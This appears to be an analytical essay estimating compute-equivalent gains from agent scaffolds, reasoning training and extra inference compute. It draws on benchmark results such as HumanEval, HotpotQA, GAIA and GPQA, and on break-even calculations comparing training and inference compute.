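With LATS, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8 percent of HumanEval tasks, compared with 80.1 percent for plain GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's training compute, but Davidson and colleagues estimated a ratio of ten, so the compute-equivalent gain is above 10. Assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute gives a similar answer. GPT-3.5 with chain of thought scored 46.9 percent, 33 points below GPT-4, and LATS added 37 points to that score, a gain of about 13. The two methods agree because HumanEval scores rose steeply between the two models.

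Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS uses 80 times as much inference compute as a single answer, because it runs eight rounds with five programs per round and two model calls per program. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compute-optimally, GPT-4 would be about 3.2 times as large, so GPT-3.5 with LATS would use roughly 25 times as much compute per task as a single GPT-4 answer.

### Why the figure of 400 is weak

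The gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400, comes from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The 39 is LATS's lead over ReAct in points, both using GPT-3.5. The 15 is the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they answer directly, which comes from Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*. Chen and colleagues also tested both models with other prompts, and the choice makes a large difference:

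| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap | Implied gain for LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.4 | 37.2 | 14.8 | 430 |
| Chain of thought | 28.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 | 200 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 42.0 | 10.6 | 4,800 |

ReAct is the baseline for the 39 points, so the last row is the most consistent choice, but it gives the least believable number. Each score in the table comes from 500 questions, so if the samples are independent, the 14.8-point gap has a sampling margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. With that error alone, the gain could be anywhere from about 80 to 17,000. The gain also depends on the assumed compute ratio. The formula gives 66 if GPT-4 took 5 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, and 2,400 if it took 20 times as much.

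The 39-point lead is also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues used only 100 questions, and after each answer the test environment told the agent whether it was right, a signal that someone with a real question doesn't have. LATS could make up to 50 attempts, and the version that scored 71 percent switched to searching only when answering from memory had failed. ReAct scored 32 percent in its basic form and 42 percent when Zhou and colleagues took the best of 250 attempts. LATS scored 63 percent with a comparable sampling budget and without the switch. Using that 21-point lead with the original slope cuts the gain from 400 to 25.

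### When no plain model can do the task

One test of Toolformer uses questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. Toolformer, which had access to a calendar, scored 27.3 percent, compared with 3.9 for GPT-J and 0.8 for GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues list this among the compute-equivalent gains above 20, but a model can't learn today's date from a larger training run. Similarly, one question in ReAct's tests was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the benchmark was written. Only the agent with web access found a current figure, and the benchmark's answer key was out of date.

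A model of any size that can only write text scores zero on repairing a server, so the compute-equivalent gain from giving it tools is undefined. Comparing a small agent with a large plain model still produces a number, but that number reflects only the size of the plain model tested.

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agents with other agents. If even the baseline has a simple scaffold, more training compute can improve its score, so a compute-equivalent gain can be calculated. In Chen and colleagues' results, Meta's Llama 2 using ReAct on HotpotQA scored 14.8 percent with 7 billion parameters and 21.2 percent with 13 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model on 500 successful runs by GPT-4 raised its score to 26.2 percent. Meta trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so extending a straight line through the two scores without fine-tuning gives a gain of about 3. The estimate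 is rough because it rests on two model sizes, but all three scores come from agents with the same tool.

Without a range of model sizes, researchers can still hold the model fixed, change the scaffold and report the difference in points.

### METR's study of GPT-4 agents

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, took this approach with 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building simple web services and answering hard questions with web access. It separated the effect of OpenAI's post-training from that of its own scaffolding:

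| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, basic scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), basic scaffold | 30% |
| Same model, more tools and a reward model | 38% |

The basic scaffold could run commands and Python code. The best scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and generated eight possible actions at every step. A reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose which action to take. The best scaffold scored 8 points higher than the basic one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

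OpenAI's post-training improved performance on METR's tasks about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. If that replacement represents ten times the training compute, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, post-training was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase on these tasks. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training, so that version's 5 percent score may be too low.

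METR concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it called the results inconclusive. METR couldn't fully retrain the model and left many obvious techniques untried. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

METR couldn't use LATS, a tree search method, because the METR tasks allow only one submission and give no feedback on whether an answer is right. Tree search also has to return to earlier states. This is easy when the state is a piece of text, but an agent can't undo an email it has sent.

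### Scaffold comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. The third used separate calls to the model as planner, actor and rater, with the rater reviewing progress and asking for revisions.

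The largest difference was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels, where it scored 56 percent with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault, which mostly affected Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. On the same level, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 6.

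Tools may explain some of this. ReAct ran with a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, both planning scaffolds have similar advantages over ReAct for Opus, as one would expect if the tools mattered more than the type of planning. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds uses the same tools on both sides.

Unlike LATS, the more structured scaffolds didn't need more compute. On the harder level, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 6 for the plan-first scaffold. Gemini with the plan-first scaffold was the most accurate combination on that level, at 86 percent, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

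Gaps of this size also appear outside GAIA. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with little elicitation effort and 62 percent with more. He also cites Ndzomga, who tested 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks in 2026 and found that changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of the systems fairly stable.

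Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that differences at every stage of running a test, from the wording of the prompt to the service that hosts the model, make any two scores hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI's analysis rates the choice of scaffold as "high impact". A note on Epoch AI's own *SWE-bench Verified* page warns that its scaffold changed significantly in February 2026, so an apparent improvement between models tested before and after that date could come partly from the scaffold.

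### Do better models make scaffolds redundant?

Instructions to reason step by step lost most of their value once models did so unprompted, and instructions to plan or check one's work could lose value for the same reason. This doesn't apply to access, because even a better model can't repair a server without a connection to it.

Goemans and colleagues, writing about the governance of systems built on models, argue that basic tools and prompts help less as models improve, while complex scaffolds with many turns and extensive tools can help more. One of their examples is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. The result is impressive, but showing that the scaffold helps more as models improve would require running it with a weaker model too.

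Starace did make that kind of comparison, having predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The gaps between the best and worst scaffold for three Anthropic models, from weakest to strongest, were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Easier level | Harder level | Harder level, faults counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
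| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |

The prediction held on the easier level but not on the harder one. It is less certain that Opus depended most on its scaffold on the harder level, because Haiku ranks first in the last column. GPT-5.5 had small gaps on both levels, so the pattern may also be specific to Anthropic's models.

A scaffold can add fewer points to a stronger model's score and still be about as useful. On HumanEval, LATS added 37 points to GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought score but only 13 to plain GPT-4's. GPT-4 had far fewer failures left to fix, and LATS helped both models about equally when measured by the share of failures it eliminated, which was 69 percent for GPT-3.5 and 63 percent for GPT-4.

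A model can also be too weak to benefit from a scaffold. When Schick and colleagues applied their method to smaller models, those with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most tools. Haiku scored only 23 percent on GAIA's easier level with the plan-first scaffold, far below its result with either of the other scaffolds. Most likely, a given scaffold does little for a model too weak to use it, helps a stronger one, and becomes redundant when the model can do the task alone. On harder tasks, a model would need to be stronger before the scaffold became redundant, which fits the difference between Starace's two levels.

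Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a model that reasons at length may do much of the planning itself. Repeating the experiment with reasoning on would be a fairer test of whether the scaffold is redundant for current models.

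## Reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain

Models that plan and check their work without instructions have usually learned to do so through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as competition math or coding tasks with tests. In outline, this reasoning training has four steps:

1. Give a finished language model a problem and have it write many chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
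2. Check the answers automatically.
3. Adjust the model's parameters so that chains leading to right answers become more likely and the others less likely.
4. Repeat with thousands of other problems.

The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Habits that lead to right answers, such as trying a second method, become more common during training, and chains of reasoning grow longer if longer ones succeed more often. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 training steps, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

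OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and probably built it on GPT-4o. At its highest reasoning setting, o1 scored 77 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of MATH, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. The joint article estimates that the extra training probably used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

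Reasoning training was a post-training enhancement by Davidson and colleagues' definition, because it came after the initial training and used little compute. But unlike prompting or voting, it changes the model's parameters, and a developer can keep adding more of it until it uses as much compute as pretraining.

Researchers also disagree about how much a model learns from reasoning training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter article, presents reinforcement learning as strengthening behavior already latent in the pretrained model. Its main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve math scores more than training on millions of worked examples. The article accepts that later training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to tell which skills are new. Minerva shows how much latent ability a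 model can have, since its samples often contained right answers that voting failed to select.

If reasoning training mostly draws out latent ability, its gain should depend on the pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled test with small models that solve chess puzzles. At each model size, versions with more pretraining also did better after fine-tuning on written reasoning, the stage before reinforcement learning. A compute-equivalent gain measured on one pretrained model may therefore not hold for a weaker or stronger one.

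### Epoch AI's estimate

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1:

1. Collect the pretraining compute and test scores of several models in one family, in this case OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that gives the score for any amount of compute.
3. Pair a reasoning model with the plain model it probably came from.
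4. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
5. Divide this by the plain model's training compute.

The simplest sigmoid becomes a straight line when one replaces each score P with its log-odds, L(P) = ln(P/(1 − P)). If log-odds rise by b for every tenfold increase in compute, and the plain model lies on the curve, then

log₁₀(CEG) = (L(P*) − L(P)) / b

where P is the plain model's score and P* the reasoning model's. On GPQA Diamond, going from 48 to 77 percent raises the log-odds by 1.29. Epoch AI's estimate of about 9 for this pair corresponds to a slope of about 1.35 on such a curve. A slope of 1 would give a gain of 19, and a slope of 2 would give 4.4.

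Epoch AI repeated the calculation for MATH level 5 and a mock AIME, and for other OpenAI reasoning models. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Many gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey are of similar size, but here a single kind of training produced the gain on several tests. Epoch AI also found some improvement on most of the other benchmarks it checked.

It couldn't extend the estimate to most other developers, because there were too few scores to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models, and no compute estimates for Gemini. Comparing DeepSeek's plain model, V3, with the later R1 would also understate the gain. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training.

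### How much comes from thinking longer

A reasoning model usually generates far more text than its predecessor, so the gain combines the effect of training with the effect of additional inference compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers a way to separate the two effects, because users can switch its "extended thinking" on or off. Epoch AI compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first without extended thinking and then with it at three token budgets. It assumed that Anthropic made the newer model by adding reasoning training to the older one.

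The total gain was again around 10, with reasoning training and longer thinking contributing about equally. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, each contributed a factor of about 3.2.

But even with extended thinking off, the new model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one, so some of the gain attributed to training came from writing more. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used Epoch AI's data to compare the two models at equal length. He drew a line through the new model's scores at different token counts and found the old model only slightly below it. Most of the improvement came from using reasoning chains about 30 times as long.

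On a set of AIME problems, the slope of that line for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, which would take its score from 20 to 80 percent with 100 times as many. At that rate, doubling or tripling the number of tokens adds 9 to 14 points, so Epoch AI's even split probably credits training with too much of the gain. The two effects can't be fully separated, though, because training also enables the model to make good use of a long chain. A model without reasoning training might gain much less from 30 times as many tokens.

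### Which way the errors point

The choice of model pairs could make the estimate too high. OpenAI may have built o3, a later reasoning model, on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. If the starting model was stronger, part of the apparent gain from reasoning came from better pretraining.

New data make this less worrying. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, along with scores on Anthropic's index of general capabilities:

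| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, so better pretraining explains little of the difference in their capability, whichever base models OpenAI started from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. This supports Epoch AI's pairing, although equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a pretrained base. Reasoning training also may not have been the only change after pretraining.

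Later models in the GPT series had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute caused all their improvement. This makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too small, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If better methods were responsible for half the rise in log-odds, the true curve would be half as steep and a gain of 9 would become 81. A smaller effect pushes the estimate up. If GPT-4o scored above the fitted curve because of its better methods, the calculation includes that advantage in o1's gain.

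The problem would be worse for a curve that included the newest models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A curve fitted across that change without accounting for better methods would attribute far too much of the improvement to compute.

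Unequal token use inflates the estimate of the gain from training alone, but not of the combined gain from training and longer thinking. The small number of models could make the result too high or too low. Contamination could too, because test questions that leaked into the training data may have raised the scores of either model in a pair.

Scores near the maximum also make the estimated gain less certain. If o1's rise from 50 to 95 percent on MATH level 5 represents a tenfold gain, two more percentage points would make it fifteenfold on the same curve.

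### A rough update from the 2026 data

The index scores give another estimate, which doesn't depend on a single math or science test. GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o mainly in its larger pretraining run, and o1 and o3 both scored higher than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took R times as much training compute as GPT-4o, the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training and longer thinking was more than R for both o1 and o3.

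A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gives 10 index points for each R-fold increase in compute. The 15.5-point improvement for o1 is then equivalent to R^1.55 times the compute, and the 22-point improvement for o3 to R^2.2 times. OpenAI hasn't disclosed R. If it was 5, the gains are about 12x for o1 and 35x for o3. If it was 10, they are about 35x and 160x.

These figures fit a gain of 10 or more better than a gain near 1, but they rest on only two plain models. GPT-4.5 probably also benefited from better training methods. If so, compute alone would have added fewer than 10 points, and the gains would be even larger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores came from different evaluation settings, which could raise or lower the result.

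### A cost that is no longer small

Fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey took at most about 10 percent of the original training compute. The available figures for reinforcement learning in reasoning models range from almost nothing to about as much as pretraining:

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% |
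| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% |

The first three figures are estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2025. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost roughly $1 million. The figures for the Microsoft and Nvidia models look extremely low partly because their developers first fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other reasoning models, whose training the table leaves out. The Grok 4 figure is Ord's reading of a chart in xAI's launch video of July 2025.

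Spending on reasoning training rose quickly because developers started from so little. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to spend hundreds of millions or billions. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI pointed out that, at this rate, reasoning training would soon match the scale of the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

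In June 2025, the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. By January 2026, its analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling it up. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure describes one supplier's work and does not measure how any model's compute was divided.

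Some companies now improve products mainly through post-training. Cursor, a coding company, built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the newer model's improvement to larger-scale reinforcement learning, 25 times as many synthetic tasks and new training methods, but doesn't report how much compute was used. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier was coming to require more resources than many researchers have, as pretraining already did by early 2023.

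According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and often far less. Reinforcement learning for those models must therefore have taken less than 10²⁶ operations each, but its share of the training compute can't be worked out from this figure.

When reasoning training uses a large share of training compute, the gain has to be calculated differently. If it takes r times as much compute as pretraining, total training compute is 1 + r times the pretraining compute, so the gain should be divided by 1 + r to compare models at equal training compute. A gain of 10 becomes about 9.1 if r is 0.1, and 5 if the two stages use the same amount of compute.

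Even this leaves out the experiments needed to find good problems and training methods. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

### What further reinforcement learning buys

Ord used charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3 to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Comparisons between o1 and o3 at different token counts fit this pattern, since ten times as much reinforcement learning raised performance about as much as using three times as many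 tokens.

One reason for the low returns is that reinforcement learning provides little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model can learn from predicting every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate a chain of 10,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information gained at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for models of o1's generation.

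Ord also drew on earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute. Achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If the gain is spread evenly, each tenfold increase is worth about as much as a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute (the cube root of 10).

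Whether that is worth the compute depends on how much reinforcement learning already uses. Raising reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9 percent. Going from 10 to 100 percent multiplies the total by 1.8, still less than 2.2. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.5, so a developer would gain more by spending the compute on pretraining. Ord concluded in November 2025 that one or two more jumps were possible before scaling would require much more total compute.

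Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how reliable these numbers are, because they come from slopes estimated from a few points on charts with unlabeled axes, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study, at much smaller scales than o1, a newer training method produced a slope more than twice as steep as a common older one did. If a doubling carried over to frontier models, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would improve performance about as much as a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining compute. That is close to the 5.5-fold increase in training cost at the point where Ord's figures make it a poor investment.

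The reply also includes a prediction that the cost of long reasoning will fall. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach that score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

Broader measures of progress can't settle the disagreement. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, although the change began some months before o1's release. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer argues that the acceleration was at OpenAI, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. A later start to large-scale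 reasoning training could explain Anthropic's delay, but so could AI coding agents speeding up its research, and pretraining was improving at the same time.

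## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

Much of the advantage of reasoning models comes from writing more for each answer, which uses extra compute on every question, while a larger training run uses its extra training compute only once. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't account for this difference, so a full comparison has to count training and inference compute together.

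### Curves of equal performance

An equal-performance curve shows the combinations of training compute and inference compute per answer that give a model the same test score. If the horizontal axis is training compute and the vertical axis is inference compute, both on logarithmic scales, moving up and to the left along the curve replaces training compute with inference compute.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search can replace training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The programs combined a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jones trained many networks and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. On a 9×9 board, a program with ten times the training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This exchange rate held until the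 search shrank to a single position, because a program must run its network at least once to choose a move. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

For language models, curves of equal performance are roughly L-shaped when training compute is on the horizontal axis and inference compute is on the vertical axis. The horizontal arm exists because a model must process the question and write an answer, however well trained it is. The vertical arm exists because extra inference compute eventually stops helping a weak model. Accuracy levels off with voting or an imperfect verifier, and even a perfect verifier is useless if the model never produces a right answer. A developer can trade one kind of compute for the other only near the corner of the L.

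The size of that region depends on the technique. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives estimates from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, here converted from orders of magnitude:

| Technique | Most training compute it can save | Inference compute this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 10× | 28× |
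| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× |

By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, a technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute by using somewhat more than one additional order of magnitude of the other. Repeated sampling with a check that takes little compute has the widest range but the worst rate, because it needs two orders of magnitude more inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute saved. Developers can combine techniques to extend the range, though Epoch AI expects even the combined range to cover only a few orders of magnitude.

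### A break-even example

Suppose a developer has a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would multiply its inference compute by 100. The developer could instead train a compute-optimal model with ten times the compute, which would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and so use about 3.2 times as much inference compute per token. By the definition of the gain, both options would score the same on the test used to measure it.

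If a plain answer is 500 tokens long, the original model needs 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 500, or 7 × 10¹³ operations, to write one. The two options then compare as follows:

| | Original model with enhancement | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training (operations) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Each answer (operations) | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The larger model takes 5.3 × 10²⁴ more operations to train, and the enhancement takes 6.8 × 10¹⁵ more operations per answer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even point of roughly 780 million answers, below which the enhancement uses less compute in total.

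More generally, if the original model had D training tokens, a plain answer has t tokens, and the enhancement multiplies inference compute by m, the break-even number of queries is

Q = 3 × (D/t) × (CEG − 1) / (m − √CEG)

The size of the model cancels out. If m is smaller than √CEG, there is no break-even point, and the enhancement uses less compute however many questions people ask. Putting some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates into the formula, with the same D and t, gives:

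| Technique | CEG | Inference multiplier | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | 20 | 1 | none |
| Chain of thought | 9 | 10 | 9.6 billion |
| Verifier with 100 candidates | 26 | 200 | 1.1 billion |
| LATS agent | 10 | 80 | 980 million |

These gains come from different tests and models, and the table treats lower bounds as exact values, so only the rough sizes matter.

For a popular product, 780 million queries is very few. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so a single question from each would pass the break-even point. By contrast, a laboratory with 10,000 hard research problems would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations to run the enhancement on all of them, some 75,000 times less than the extra training. Compute-heavy inference therefore makes sense for a few demanding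 uses, but a larger training run is better for mass deployment unless the enhancement needs almost no extra compute.

A company with many users can still reserve compute-heavy methods for hard questions. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a system can use 1,000 times as much compute on a difficult math problem as on a simple one, while a larger pretraining run raises the compute needed for every answer. In the example, if no more than about 2 percent of questions use the enhancement, the average answer takes less than 3.2 times as much compute as a plain one, and the original model uses less compute than the larger one at any volume. This comparison leaves out the better answers that the larger model would give to many of the other 98 percent of questions.

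The break-even point also depends on answer length, and falls to 78 million queries if plain answers are 5,000 tokens long instead of 500. It would change again if measured in money rather than operations. A developer pays for training up front but for queries over time, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Later queries should therefore be cheaper, which favors the enhancement. Part of that fall comes from newer models, though, so the developer may replace both options before reaching break-even.

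Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, apply the same reasoning to stopping a training run early and making up the difference with repeated sampling. In one example, a developer skips 80 percent of a 3-trillion-token run and uses 16 times as much compute per answer. They calculate that this reduces total compute as long as the model generates fewer than 937 million answers of 1,024 tokens. Their formula assumes that training on a token takes six times as much compute as generating one. With the usual factor of three (6N operations against 2N), the limit is about 470 million answers.

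Break-even compares two fixed options, but a developer who can choose any point along the curve can look for the cheapest one. Suppose a laboratory spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and can trade them at equal rates. Training with 10 times as much would cut inference to 10 units, so the total would fall from 101 to 20. If saving β orders of magnitude of training compute takes α orders of inference compute, Epoch AI proves that total compute is lowest when

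training share = α / (α + β)

If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces one of inference compute, the developer should split total compute evenly between them. If it replaces two, training should get two thirds. One share is more than ten times the other only when the exchange rate is very uneven. This result assumes that the developer can predict demand and that training and inference compute can still be traded at the chosen point, which they can't on either arm of the L-shaped trade-off curve.

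### A small model against one 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra inference compute could replace training compute on 500 MATH problems. They compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. The small model used extra compute either to revise its answers or to search for a solution with a verifier that scored each step, while the larger model gave one answer to each problem.

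They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. For each level, they used the strategy that had worked best on a separate set of problems. The model did best on easy problems when it kept revising one answer, while harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the strategy by difficulty matched the performance of ordinary best-of-n sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

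To make the comparison fair, the small model received all the compute that its smaller size had saved, in both training and use. Let M be the ratio of model sizes and R the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number of training tokens. The small model can then use

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual inference compute. The saving in training adds a lot to each answer if there are few answers, and very little if there are many. With M = 14, the three values of R in the experiment give:

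| Tokens in use per training token (R) | Inference multiplier for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

On easy and medium problems, the small model often beat the larger one, especially when R was low. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute barely helped, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues concluded that inference and training compute are not interchangeable one for one. Difficulty here is relative to the model. A problem that the small model almost never solves lies beyond the vertical part of its curve, where a larger inference budget doesn't help.

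The comparison favors the small model, so its wins on easier problems are less secure than its failure on the hardest ones. The larger model was a fairly weak baseline because it had more parameters but no more training data, which isn't compute-optimal, and it couldn't sample or search. The matched compute budget also leaves out the 2,048 attempts per problem used to measure difficulty, far more than the small model could use to solve any of them. The difficulty levels came from the answer key, although a verifier's estimates worked nearly as well for choosing a strategy.

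Halder and Pehlevan reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of sampling with a judge. In their model, drawing more samples had less of an advantage over adding training data as the task became harder, and had no advantage unless the judge was good enough.

Later experiments compared models that differed more in size. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a search strategy tuned to it outscored a 405-billion-parameter one on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME competition. The result shows that a small model can score high on competition math, but the large model again used only a chain of thought and might score higher still with the same search.

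### Exchange rates from public test results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) uses public test results to estimate how much inference compute replaces training compute in recent models. It groups models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated on each test, then averages the best ten scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score of 70 percent, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The paper estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or a factor of 25. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is very close to the rate for Hex.

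The ratio of tokens also overstates the ratio of compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the models trained with ten times the compute were 3.2 times as large, each of their tokens would take 3.2 times as much compute. Using 25 times as many tokens on the smaller model would take only about 8 times as much compute per answer as the larger model, and 14 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as much. The correction is smaller for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token.

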